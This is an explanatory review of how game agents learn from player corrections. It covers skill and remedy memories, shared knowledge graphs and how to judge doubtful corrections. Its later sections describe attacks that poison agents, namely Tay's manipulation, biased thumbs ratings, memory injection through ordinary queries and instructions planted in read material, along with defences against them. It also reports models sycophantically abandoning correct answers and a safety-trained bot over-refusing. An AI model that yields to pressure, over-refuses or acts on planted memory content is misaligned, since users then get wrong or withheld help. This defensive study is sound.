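Guanzhi Wang, Yuqi Xie and colleagues brought the skill library to Minecraft in 2023 with Voyager. Without a player teaching it, Voyager sets itself tasks, writes programs to carry them out and checks whether the programs worked. It keeps the successful ones in the library and reuses them in later tasks.

A library of successful programs leaves out much of what an agent could learn from its failures. *MineEvolve* (2026) describes a Minecraft agent that stores lessons from both successes and failures. After each step of a plan, the system records whether the step succeeded, what changed in the world and the inventory, the type of any failure, how much progress the agent made and whether it got stuck. A language model turns successes into skills. If the agent fails repeatedly or gets stuck, the model writes a "remedy" that describes when the problem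 occurs and how to repair the plan.

For example, the agent may try to craft a tool in its inventory when the recipe needs the larger grid of a crafting table. It must then obtain and place a table before trying again. The next time the agent plans such a recipe, the system can insert this step into the unfinished part of the plan without changing the completed steps. If the repaired plan works, it becomes a skill.

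Before saving an entry, the system checks that it is complete, that its trigger matches something the game reports, and that the agent can carry it out. It rejects vague advice such as "be more careful" and anything that conflicts with an existing high-confidence entry.

On hard tasks, such as making diamond tools, MineEvolve succeeded 37.1% of the time with this detailed feedback, 30.0% with free-form summaries of its attempts, and 27.1% when it recorded only success or failure. Remedies alone also helped more than skills alone. Appelgren and Lascarides' tower-building agent likewise learned more from full corrections than from "no". But MineEvolve gets its details from the game, whose data doesn't include players' opinions, such as that a house is too big.

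The researchers froze the agent's memory at several points and tested the agent on hard tasks it had not practised. The success rate was 25.1% with an empty memory, 29.7% after 50 episodes and 35.0% after 400. By then the agent had stored 143 skills and 191 remedies, but almost half of the improvement came from the first 50 episodes.

### Sharing lessons between agents

*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) let groups of three agents share what they learned while exploring separate Minecraft worlds for 30 game days. Because the system uses no human feedback, its results are evidence about how agents can keep and share lessons but don't measure how well players can teach them.

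Each agent stores private memories, such as the locations of its camps and chests, separately from experience that might help other agents. Every two game days, a language model merges the agents' written experience into a shared graph that links related concepts. The agents share their programs unchanged, and only the agent that wrote a program can revise or retire it.

The researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Each version had 30 agents in total:

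| Version | Average deaths per agent | Agents with diamond tools | Agents that obtained obsidian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 16.2 | 24 | 6 |
| No sharing | 17.4 | 21 | 2 |
| Written experience shared without merging | 17.6 | 14 | 0 |
| No private memories | 11.6 | 19 | 0 |
| No lasting memory, reflection or skills | 27.9 | 16 | 0 |

Memory as a whole reduced deaths considerably, but sharing memories made little difference to survival. Sharing may have helped agents obtain obsidian, which takes many steps, although six agents against two is weak evidence. Agents without private memories died least often, perhaps because they took fewer risks, such as working beside lava to make obsidian.

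Agents that shared their written experience without merging it did worse on diamond tools than agents that didn't share it at all. Yuan and colleagues suggest that many similar accounts of the same failure crowded out the useful rule. Missing knowledge was not the only problem, since two of these agents had the complete procedure for making obsidian and followed it for days but still failed.

Between 62% and 65% of the programs that agents ran came from another agent. Each agent had written only about a third of the programs available to it, so agents seem to have used other agents' programs about as readily as their own. With the main language model, 94% of calls to other agents' programs ran without an error, though a call can run without an error and still fail to achieve the agent's goal.

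A game could use a similar division to share crafting procedures between players while keeping the location of someone's treasure chest private. But in OpenKAGE, a language model decides which layer an entry belongs to, so a mislabelled chest location could end up in the shared graph.

Stored lessons can also help agents that run on a different model. The researchers gave one group's shared graph and programs to new agents that used a different language model. These agents died an average of 19.7 times, compared with 25.7 for agents that started with nothing. Seven of the nine found diamonds, compared with three of nine that started with nothing. A studio could therefore replace its model and keep much of what players had taught the old one.

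### What a note cannot change

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 stores what it learns from people and from practice in its weights. Most of its training data came from recordings of people playing. In some sessions, one person gave live instructions for another to carry out, while in others, players described their own actions afterwards. People also proposed tasks for its later training.

In the Viking survival game, Gemini can set SIMA 2's practice tasks and score its attempts from 0 to 100. The agent's scores eventually rose above 50, the threshold for success, across an entire fixed set of tasks. For comparison, the SIMA Team observed that people new to a game could learn its mechanics and layout within two or three tasks.

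Training of this kind can improve how an agent moves and what it recognises, which a written note can do only indirectly. ARCHITECT's stored corrections could help it work around bad grasps, but they did not improve the component that proposed those grasps. If a game agent's vision model cannot recognise a lopsided cube, it will probably need labelled examples, as the block-world agent did. OpenKAGE does not test this because its agents receive text descriptions of the world instead of images.

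An agent can use a stored correction on its next attempt, whereas adapting a robot model with 7 billion parameters takes hours of computing, even with as few as a thousand demonstrations, according to Chen and colleagues. A person can also easily delete a stored correction until the system combines it with others. OpenKAGE clears the agents' written experience after merging it, so removing one agent's mistake could mean editing a concept that other agents helped to write.

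Memory also adds to the computation needed to run the agent. OpenKAGE processed about 4.2 times as much text as the version without memory and took about 1.6 times as long. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* for changing the weights, because an edit adds no computation to later steps. Their agent does household tasks in a text-based world. Between periods of work, it looks for recurring mistakes and edits its own weights, without human help or ordinary training.

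In one 7.7-hour session, the agent found that many of its replies reached the length limit before it had chosen an action. It changed one part of its network to reduce this habit, and its success rate on new tasks rose from 41.6% to 45.2%. The agent tests each edit against the unchanged network and undoes those that do not help. After four sessions, one edit remained. Weight changes can therefore be reversed too, if the system keeps the old version. The method suits a general habit such as rambling, but a note is a much simpler way to record which chest holds a player's weapons.

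### When stored lessons go wrong

Memories can fail even when every player is honest, because two players may give contradictory instructions, such as to build high walls and to build low ones. MEMO would remove the contradictory advice when it groups its entries, and MineEvolve would reject the newer instruction if it had high confidence in the older one. OpenKAGE first checks whether both entries could be right under different conditions, such as day and night. This approach is the most promising for players' preferences, as long as the system treats the player's identity as one of those conditions.

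An agent may also retrieve the wrong lesson. OpenKAGE finds concepts that match the agent's goal, then follows links to related ones. Before normalisation, the weight of a link is

exp(*z*/τ) · *s*^(1/τ),

where *z* measures the link's relevance to the goal, *s* increases as earlier searches use the linked concept, and τ controls how random the choice is. If τ is 1, a concept with a strength of 10 has ten times the weight of an equally relevant one with a strength of 1. The strength depends on how often the system has retrieved the concept and not on whether the advice worked, so a popular but poor lesson can keep crowding out a better one. ARCHITECT avoids the problem by loading every lesson each time. That works for a handful of corrections, but language models tend to perform worse as their prompts get longer.

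Other lessons become outdated. If a game update removed a recipe's need for a crafting table, MineEvolve's old remedy might still have high confidence from past successes, and the system could reject the correct replacement as a conflict. Thea reduces this risk for facts that change often by storing them outside its long-term memory. It records where each object is and when the robot last saw it, and gives the model an updated summary before every decision.

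OpenKAGE also records how often each program succeeds and fails, which could reveal when an update has broken one. But only the agent that wrote a program can retire it, and in a commercial game that agent might belong to someone who no longer plays.

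## Deciding whether a player's correction is true

Some stored lessons are wrong from the start. A player may send the agent to a chest that somebody moved an hour ago, or confuse two similar houses. Players also see different parts of the world. In the Minecraft building game used in *BAP v2* (2025), only one of the two partners can see the target structure, so the builder has to rely on that partner's description. Yet most of the systems described so far treat every correction as true.

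### What could settle the question

How an agent should handle a doubtful correction depends on what could show whether it is true. "The vase is on shelf six" is a factual claim that the agent can check by walking to the shelf. "Dump trucks must not be yellow", one of the rules in the truck-assembly experiment, is a convention, so only people can confirm it. "That house is too big" is a personal judgement, and two players can disagree about it without either being wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies what an agent should do when a user's stored preference seems to change, defines the truth about a preference partly by what the user confirms.

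An agent cannot always tell from the wording which kind of claim a player is making. "That tower is too tall" might express the player's taste, or it might mean that the tower exceeds the server's height limit, which the agent can test by measuring the tower. The agent may have to ask which the player means before deciding how to check the claim.

### Believing, looking or asking

*Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GAVA for handling factual corrections. The agent can accept the correction, reject it, inspect the world or ask the speaker, and picks the option with the lowest expected loss.

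Suppose an agent loses 10 points for holding a wrong belief and 1 point for walking to shelf six, where it can check whether the player's correction is true. If the correction is 70% likely to be true, the agent loses an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3 points by accepting it and 7 by rejecting it, so it should check. If the correction is 95% likely to be true, the agent loses an average of only 0.5 points by accepting it, so it should accept without checking. The agent loses the fewest points by checking whenever the probability is between 10% and 90%.

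The cost of asking also depends on the speaker. If both kinds of mistake cost the same amount *L*, GAVA's formula becomes

*R*(ask) = *c* + (1 − γ)*F* + γ(1 − η)*L*

Here *c* is the cost of the question, γ is the probability that the player gives a usable answer, and η is the probability that a usable answer is correct. *F* is the expected loss from accepting or rejecting without more information, whichever is lower. In the example, *L* is 10 and *F* is 3. If a question costs 0.5 points and the player always answers, the best choice changes with the player's reliability:

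| Answers that are correct | Expected cost of asking | Best choice if the agent can look | Best choice if it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | Ask | Ask |
| 95% | 1.0 | Ask or look | Ask |
| 90% | 1.5 | Look | Ask |
| 80% | 2.5 | Look | Ask |
| 70% | 3.5 | Look | Accept |

If a player ignores one question in five, the cost in the 95% row rises from 1.0 to 1.5, and looking becomes the better choice.

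The formula assumes that answers are equally reliable whether the original correction was true or false. A player who misremembers the shelf will probably give the same wrong answer again, so the agent often learns less from "Are you sure?" than the formula suggests. It may learn more by asking when the player last saw the vase, or by asking somebody else.

### How well GAVA worked

Cheng and colleagues tested GAVA in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In one task, the agent has to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and the simulated speaker claims that the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. GAVA gives the claim a 50% chance of being true and decides to look. The cabinet is closed, which neither supports nor contradicts the claim, so the agent opens it and finds only a glass bottle and a plate. ALFWorld always lists everything in an open container, so the agent can reject the claim.

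The researchers wrote a true and a false correction about an object's location for each of 162 checkpoints, which are moments early in a task. They worded each correction in a neutral, a doubtful and an authoritative way, which made 972 corrections. GAVA judged all of them correctly. A method that always inspected did too, because looking took little effort and always gave a conclusive answer. When the researchers stopped GAVA from treating an object's absence from a complete list as evidence, it still accepted the true corrections but rejected none of the false ones.

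GAVA's possible advantage is therefore in saving effort. In another experiment, an action cost 1 point, a question 1.75 and a wrong belief 6. The researchers gave GAVA prior knowledge of where objects usually are, based on counts from ALFWorld's training data. To compare the claimed location with one alternative, it used

π = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *n*′ + 2),

where *n* and *n*′ are the number of times the object appeared in each place. If saltshakers had appeared 17 times on countertops and once in a cabinet, GAVA would give "on the countertop" a probability of 18/20, or 90%. Accepting the claim would then cost 0.6 points on average, less than a single action.

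In 340 scenarios kept separate from the training data, this knowledge reduced the average penalty for actions and questions by 0.49 points per scenario compared with GAVA at even odds, and by 0.56 compared with always inspecting. Counting the penalties for GAVA's four wrong decisions lowers these reductions to 0.42 and 0.49. The reductions were similar in 308 further scenarios, where the researchers also tested a method that had the same prior knowledge and could ask but not inspect. GAVA's average penalty was 0.21 points lower than that method's, but the uncertainty was large enough that the difference could be zero or favour the other method.

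The savings are small, about half an action per correction, and every method completed every task. The researchers also chose the costs and the speakers' reliability themselves, and the false corrections named another reachable location at random instead of imitating people's mistakes. A game agent that relies on vision could overlook a vase behind a plant and reject a true correction, which could not happen with ALFWorld's complete lists.

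### When a question is worth the interruption

Language models do not seem to reliably weigh the drawbacks of asking against the risk of a mistake on their own. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) simulated a robot that could act on its own diagnosis of a failure or ask a person who was right 80% of the time. If the penalty is 3 points for asking and 10 for a wrong repair, the robot should ask when its own diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. If the penalty for asking rises to 6 points, that threshold drops to 24%. The paper tested six fairly small open models, and how often they asked did not track a fourfold change in the penalty for asking. Their stated confidence was not a useful guide either. The paper recommends deciding whether to ask from the model's measured accuracy and the stated penalties.

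*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people with language models in Minecraft building dialogues and found that people mostly asked about the task, such as the colour or position of a block, and did not ask every time an instruction was ambiguous. Unlike the models, people also interrupted to check a pattern they thought they had noticed, with questions such as "repeat here?". A question like that could save a player a good deal of building when an agent is learning what "every other" means.

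*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) tested how many questions people will tolerate from an assistant. In the study, 76 people recreated pictures with an image-generating assistant that could ask up to 15 questions per picture. They could stop answering at any time, and typically answered three. The researchers had trained one version of the assistant to recover details they had removed from requests. With this version, people answered an average of 2.81 questions, compared with 4.90 for the untrained one, and their pictures matched the originals better. They also finished sooner, although each question was about 21 words longer. Participants could earn a bonus for good results, so players in the middle of a game may be less patient.

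A player with several agents has even less attention for each of them. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search for missing information before they ask. If the information exists with probability *p* and each search would find it with probability α, the chance that the next search succeeds after *k* failures is

*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)ᵏ)

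With *p* = 0.8 and α = 0.5, this chance falls from 40% to 33%, 25% and 17% after one, two and three failures. At some point, the agent should stop searching and ask. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking earlier, because the player can answer while it works. It can also keep searching in the meantime and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In simulations, a policy that estimated how much the agents' questions would delay one another cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

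Questions can also make people less careful. In an experiment with 180 people (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Is That Clear?*), an assistant recommended things such as a smart lock or an apartment, either straight away or after asking two questions about the person's preferences. Some recommendations broke a requirement that the person had been told to follow. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. Those who had answered questions were also more satisfied with the assistant, but spent less time reading its recommendations. They were especially likely to miss an error in a part of the recommendation that a question had covered. If an agent has just asked a player about the colour of a roof, the player may therefore be less likely to notice that the roof is in the wrong place.

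### Giving up a correct belief

An agent that has already worked out the right answer may abandon it when a player objects. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 current models correct solutions to engineering problems, along with a message from a student who insisted that the work was wrong and said that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed with it. On problems that the models had solved themselves, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution 1.6% of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash 50%. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 95.5% of the problems, confirmed only 78% of the correct solutions. The study did not include a neutral question about correct work, so some of the rejections may reflect a general tendency to find fault.

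Models also differ in which kind of objection sways them. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested 11 models on moral questions, with users either stating the opposite opinion or merely challenging the answer. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 points for the opposite opinion and 22 for the challenge. Developers who test an agent only with "Are you sure?" could therefore miss the kind of objection that sways it most. Both kinds had much larger effects on questions where the model's own answers had varied.

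On arithmetic problems, changing an answer was sometimes the right response. When a user pressed it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers far more readily than correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing new work, and when a user stated the opposite opinion, it gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

Time to think may also affect how well a model responds. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged small open models on multiple-choice questions. If a model is right with probability *a*, gives up correct answers at rate *k* and repairs wrong ones at rate *c*, a challenge improves its accuracy when

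*a* < *c* / (*c* + *k*)

When its answers were challenged, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and gave up 13.6% of its correct ones, using replies of up to 1,024 tokens. At those rates, a challenge raises accuracy only if fewer than 76% of the answers were right to begin with. Qwen3-4B started at 66% and gained 5.7 percentage points. With replies of at most 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly. This could be a problem in a live game, where an agent has little time to think. *Not One Belief* (2026) found no benefit from challenges that gave no reason, which turned correct answers wrong but did not repair wrong ones.

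*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that methods for reducing unjustified agreement often made models less likely to change their answers when the user had real evidence. Such a model would ignore some of a player's true corrections. A fixed rule like GAVA's avoids this problem because the language model doesn't decide whether to accept a correction. The authoritative wording had no effect on GAVA, but only because the researchers gave it each correction as a ready-made claim. In a real game, a language model would probably have to extract the claim from what the player typed, and pressure could influence it then.

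If the agent rejects a correction, it should say so plainly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) warns that models may add so much agreement and hedging to a rejection that the user keeps the false belief. The agent could say, "I looked on shelf six and the vase isn't there," which is a clear statement that the player can check.

### When players contradict each other

The way to resolve a contradiction depends on the kind of claim, and so does what the agent needs to store:

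| Claim | What to store with it | What to do when players disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The vase is on shelf six | Who reported it, whether the agent has seen it, and when | Look again |
| Dump trucks must not be yellow | Which group follows the rule, and who confirmed it | Ask the group, or whoever sets its rules |
| That house is too big | Who said it, about which house and for what purpose | Keep both opinions |

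Counting how many players agree is a poor way to settle a fact, because three players may all be repeating what a fourth told them. Two conflicting reports of where a vase is may both have been true when the players made them, if somebody moved it in between. Agreement is better evidence for conventions, but two towns on the same server can have opposite rules about yellow trucks, and an agent that merged the rules would build the wrong truck in one of the towns.

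The agent does not have to choose between players' personal judgements until they want it to change something they share. If one owner of a house wants it smaller and the other does not, the agent can point out the disagreement and wait for them to decide. It should also keep these opinions out of its factual beliefs. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent uses a stored preference to personalise its help without letting its memories override objective facts.

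Each time the agent checks a player's factual claim, it also gets evidence of how reliable that player is. If 18 of a player's 20 reports have turned out to be true, the agent could give the next one a high probability and skip the trip to check it. But this record would be weak evidence of whether the player knows the town's conventions, and a player who wanted to deceive the agent could build up a good record first.

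## Players who teach the wrong thing on purpose

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter in the style of a young American woman. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a promise from Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Some users set out to make Tay post racist and sexist messages, and succeeded within hours. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after the release, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

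In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised in a blog post two days after Tay's release. Lee said Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. A week after the first release, the company accidentally put Tay back online and soon had to take it down again.

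### How much Tay learned

Users could tell Tay to repeat what they had said, which weakens the episode as evidence about learning. Neowin reported that some of the most hateful tweets were such repetitions. A chatbot that repeats a sentence on request has not necessarily learned anything, and it may reply normally to the next user. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether the company built in the ability to repeat users or Tay picked it up from them.

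Other offensive tweets were Tay's own replies. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, for example, Tay answered that it was made up. Even that answer could have come from text that Microsoft used before the release. To find out how much users had taught Tay, someone would have to ask the same questions of a copy that had never interacted with users, much as Suhr and Artzi brought back their first CerealBar agent for comparison.

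Researchers call it poisoning when someone deliberately teaches a learning system something false or harmful. Honest mistakes tend to be scattered, since one player names the wrong shelf and another confuses two houses. A hostile player can repeat the same false lesson, aim it where it will do the most damage, and reword it if the agent rejects it. This mostly spoils the player's own agent if learning is private, but when learning is shared, one player can change the agent for everyone, which makes an attack much more worthwhile.

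### Meta's second attempt at learning in public

Meta was more cautious with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that users could mark each reply with a thumb up or down, but the researchers would retrain the model in large batches, so users could not change its weights in an afternoon. Meta also made users agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose (Meta AI, 2022).

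Meta's bot still made offensive remarks in its first few days, including antisemitic ones, according to Information Age. Users had flagged 0.11% of its replies as inappropriate by then. Fortune (2022) reported that Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, told critics that the replies were painful to see but that public demonstrations were necessary. The offensive remarks presumably came from the original model, since Meta had not yet retrained it on what users said.

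In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages. About 26% of the conversations met this definition. Paid reviewers then judged samples of the messages:

| Share of messages | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
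|---|---|---|
| Users' messages that reviewers rated good | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Bot's replies that reviewers rated good | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Bot's replies that reviewers rated inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| Replies with a thumb up that reviewers also rated good | 91.7% | 80.9% |

The last row suggests that many people who were rude to the bot still rated it honestly. In adversarial conversations, reviewers approved of 80.9% of the replies that users liked and 76.6% of those that users did not rate, so a thumbs-up was still some evidence of a good reply. A developer who discarded all ratings from rude players would lose useful feedback.

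Training on players' lines had improved the models in the fantasy game LIGHT, but when Xu and colleagues trained a smaller version of BlenderBot on users' messages, the share of its replies that an automatic judge rated good fell from 83.3% to 79.0%. They got much better results by using the judge to sort the bot's past replies into good and bad ones and training on both. In the final comparison, 94.4% of the new model's replies were good, compared with 85.3% for the original.

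### Scoring messages and scoring users

In a companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues looked for ways to learn from honest users, or "helpers", while ignoring hostile ones, or "trolls". They trained a classifier on only 200 messages to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. Each simulated user supplied and labelled about ten of the messages. In the main test, half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were wrong.

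One group of methods scores each message separately:

1. Divide the training messages into several parts.
2. For each part, train a classifier on the other parts and use it to predict the labels.
3. Remove every message whose label disagrees with the prediction.
4. Train the final classifier on the messages that remain.

User-based methods start from the same predictions but also count how often each user disagrees with them. Per-user removal discards everything from users who disagree too often. A combined method discards the worst users entirely, then removes suspicious messages from everybody else. A softer method gives each message *x* the score

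*s*(*x*) = α*f*(*x*) + (1 − α)*g*

Here *f*(*x*) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the user's label, *g* is the average of this probability over the same user's other messages, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5, *f*(*x*) is 0.6 and the method keeps messages that score at least 0.5. If the user's other messages average 0.9, this message scores 0.75 and the method keeps it. If they average 0.3, the same message with the same label scores 0.45 and the method discards it.

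The table shows how often the final classifier was wrong. In every column except the first, half the users were trolls.

| Method | Helpers only | Trolls who usually give the wrong label | Trolls who often label at random | Trolls who call everything safe | Trolls who send only disguised unsafe messages and call them safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| Message removal | 5% | 19% | 8% | 20% | 31% |
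| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 38% |
| Combined removal | 5% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 28% |
| Soft user score | 4% | 15% | 9% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

In the second column, removing whole users did worse than removing individual messages, because even these trolls labelled a fifth of their messages correctly. The combined method kept more of those correct labels. The study did not test a range of troll populations between none and half, but it varied how often users gave wrong labels. Without filtering, the error rate rose steadily and reached about 50%, no better than guessing, when half of all labels were wrong.

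Ju and colleagues also tried the soft score on 527 real messages from BlenderBot users. The score identified poor messages better than a method that evaluated each message separately.

### Why a user's record helps

A single mismatch with the classifier's output is weak evidence that a label came from a troll, because the classifier has itself learned from some false labels. Suppose its output matches 70% of an honest user's labels and 40% of a troll's, and half the users are trolls. The probability that a mismatched label came from a troll is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or 67%. Removing every mismatched label would discard 30% of what honest users taught.

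Ten labels give a much clearer picture. If six disagree and four agree, the odds that the user is a troll are

(0.6 / 0.3)⁶ × (0.4 / 0.7)⁴ ≈ 6.8,

which is a probability of 87%. If only three disagree, the probability falls to 14%. These are typical records for a troll and an honest user, so the classifier can separate most of them even though it is often wrong about individual messages. The calculation assumes that each user behaves the same way throughout.

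### Patient attackers, new accounts and honest minorities

A patient attacker breaks that assumption by teaching honestly for weeks and saving the false lessons for one target. With the soft score, a good record can even help the attacker get a false message through. If the attacker's other messages average 0.9 and the false one has a probability of 0.2, the false message scores 0.55 and passes the threshold of 0.5. A method that looked at the message alone would have removed it. The combined method has some protection because it still checks individual messages from trusted users.

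New accounts have no record, so if the game trusts them by default, a banned player can open another account and start again. But a game that distrusts them learns little from newcomers, who may be the first to notice that an agent's instructions make sense only to experienced players.

The filters can also discard lessons from honest players who hold a minority view, because they measure whether a user agrees with a classifier that has learned mostly from other people. If one town on a server has its own rule about yellow trucks, its players will disagree with everyone else about them, and a filter could discard all their lessons. Even in the ordinary troll test, about 46% of the examples that the combined method discarded were not troll examples. A game could reduce this error by scoring players separately on facts, which it can check, and on local conventions, where disagreement is normal.

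No method worked against the last type of troll in the table. Filtering the data produced a worse classifier than training on the unfiltered data, perhaps because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of the disguised messages. Ju and colleagues consider this a realistic threat and left it unsolved.

### False facts and unsafe habits through ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can teach a language model the wrong thing using only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seem safer than messages because they don't let users write the model's training text. The simulated attacker had the same access as any other user but rated replies to favour false or unsafe ones. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary feedback and used them to retrain a model with 7 billion parameters.

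When 200 of 2,000 examples were hostile, the model accepted false claims about an invented animal on 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to about 81%. The model also began to write code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended programming tasks.

False facts were much harder to insert into open-ended answers. They had no noticeable effect on these answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were hostile, and appeared in only 16% of them when 5,000 of 10,000 were. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. A game agent may therefore be more likely to pick up a bad habit, such as taking items from other players' chests, than a false belief about where a chest is.

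Adding more honest feedback did not solve the problem. In the financial news test, the attack still succeeded 73% of the time when 100 hostile examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Most ordinary feedback concerns other subjects, so it does not counteract the hostile examples, which all push the model in one direction. A large player base may therefore offer less protection than one would expect from its size.

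These were small models from an earlier generation, and the researchers could not test the safeguards of commercial services. The attack also needs at least about a hundred ratings on one subject. A developer could limit how many ratings per subject count from one account, although an attacker with many accounts could get around this.

### False entries in an agent's memory

An agent can use a new memory without retraining, so a false entry can take effect almost immediately. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested agents that handled medical records, online shopping and general questions. All users of an agent shared one memory, and the attacker could only send the agent ordinary requests. On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant a false record succeeded, and the agents then followed the false reasoning in 76.8% of later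 requests on the targeted subject.

The shopping agent stored a record only if the user was satisfied with the result. That is a sensible check against honest failures, but here the user approving the record was the attacker. Records from ordinary requests weakened the attack on one medical dataset, where its success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of those requests rose from 25 to 100. The rate stayed above 80% on another medical dataset and in the shopping test.

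*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that these tests took place largely in idealised settings. More recently, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested agents on longer sequences of ordinary work in *MemoryDojo* (2026). They planted a single instruction in material that an agent read during one task, then followed the agent through its later tasks with each of five memory systems. In a game, that material could be a sign or a book left by another player.

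With GPT-5.6 Luna, the instruction influenced at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. Adapting the wording to each system raised the range to 30% to 71%. In a separate test, the agents first built up a history of about 50 harmless conversations, and the instruction then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. It had no effect on one system, but with the most vulnerable system, at least one task still went wrong in 45% of runs.

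*MemPoison* (2026) reports that existing filters, which check entries before the agent stores them, become much less effective when an attack is subtler than a directly false entry. Dong and colleagues had a similar result when they used GPT-4o to check requests. Given a narrow warning, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 hostile requests on one medical dataset but none of the 135 in the shopping test. Given a general warning, it caught 53 of the shopping requests, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests on the medical dataset, so an agent with that filter would refuse to learn from most honest users.

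An agent that stored and retrieved entries less readily would be harder to poison but would perform worse on long tasks, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026). *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) finds that researchers have done little work on defences specifically for memory, so much of the evidence for the following measures comes from other kinds of learning.

### Keeping lessons private

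If an agent uses a lesson only with the player who taught it, a hostile player has no direct way to teach other players' agents. The attack that Dong and colleagues tested depends on a shared memory, though they point out that someone who hijacks a player's account could still reach that player's private memory.

An outsider can also trick an agent's owner into teaching it the wrong thing. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies had tried to make people's AI assistants remember them as trusted sources, by hiding prompts behind links that offered to summarise a page. Its researchers found 50 different prompts in 60 days of email traffic, and how well they worked varied between assistants. A game that lets players share building plans or messages could have the same weakness.

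Private learning is slow because every player has to teach the same facts again, as SHRDLURN's players did with basic words. In OpenKAGE's Minecraft experiment, somewhat fewer agents obtained diamond tools or obsidian when they did not share what they had learned. Agents lose almost nothing by not sharing what they learn about personal preferences.

### Requiring independent players to agree

A game could hold back a shared lesson until other players confirm it. Suppose it picks three players at random, honest players always judge correctly, and hostile players always judge incorrectly. The chances of accepting a lesson are then:

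| Hostile players | False lesson, two of three must agree | False lesson, all three must agree | True lesson, two of three must agree | True lesson, all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 97.2% | 72.9% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 78.4% | 34.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 12.5% |

Requiring two votes out of three works well when few players are hostile. When 30% are hostile, the game must either accept about a fifth of false lessons or reject about two-thirds of true ones.

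The reviewers must also be independent, which is hard to guarantee. Tay's attackers coordinated, so a system that counted how many people said the same thing would have treated their messages as strongly confirmed. Picking reviewers at random is safer than counting whoever volunteers, but one person may still control many accounts. Counting each person only once, however often they repeat a lesson, is a useful minimum. *When Agents Remember Too Much* notes that one earlier attack on memory depended on storing the same text hundreds of times, which removing duplicates would prevent.

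The drawback is that the agent has to wait until enough players have seen what is being taught. This might take minutes for a common crafting recipe, but a lesson about a hidden cave that two people visit each month could be out of date before anyone confirms it.

### Protecting core concepts

Developers can bar players from changing some concepts, as Voxelurn's did with its core language after players gave "red" several meanings. This also gives developers a fixed vocabulary for checking everything else. But it protects only what they thought to include. Tay had safe, prepared answers for certain sensitive news topics, but its attackers used other subjects.

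Xu and colleagues first trained a small version of BlenderBot to give one standard refusal in unsafe conversations. In the most hostile test conversations, the share of safe replies rose from 59.8% to 99.4%, but the model gave the refusal so often elsewhere that the share of good replies dropped from 90.4% to 39.7%. When they varied the refusals and added examples of safe conversations in which the model should not refuse, it gave safe replies 99.6% of the time and the share of good replies returned to 90.4%.

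Protecting some concepts does not affect how fast the agent learns the others. Players cannot teach it anything about the protected ones, so if an update changes what "iron" can make, a developer has to teach the agent the change.

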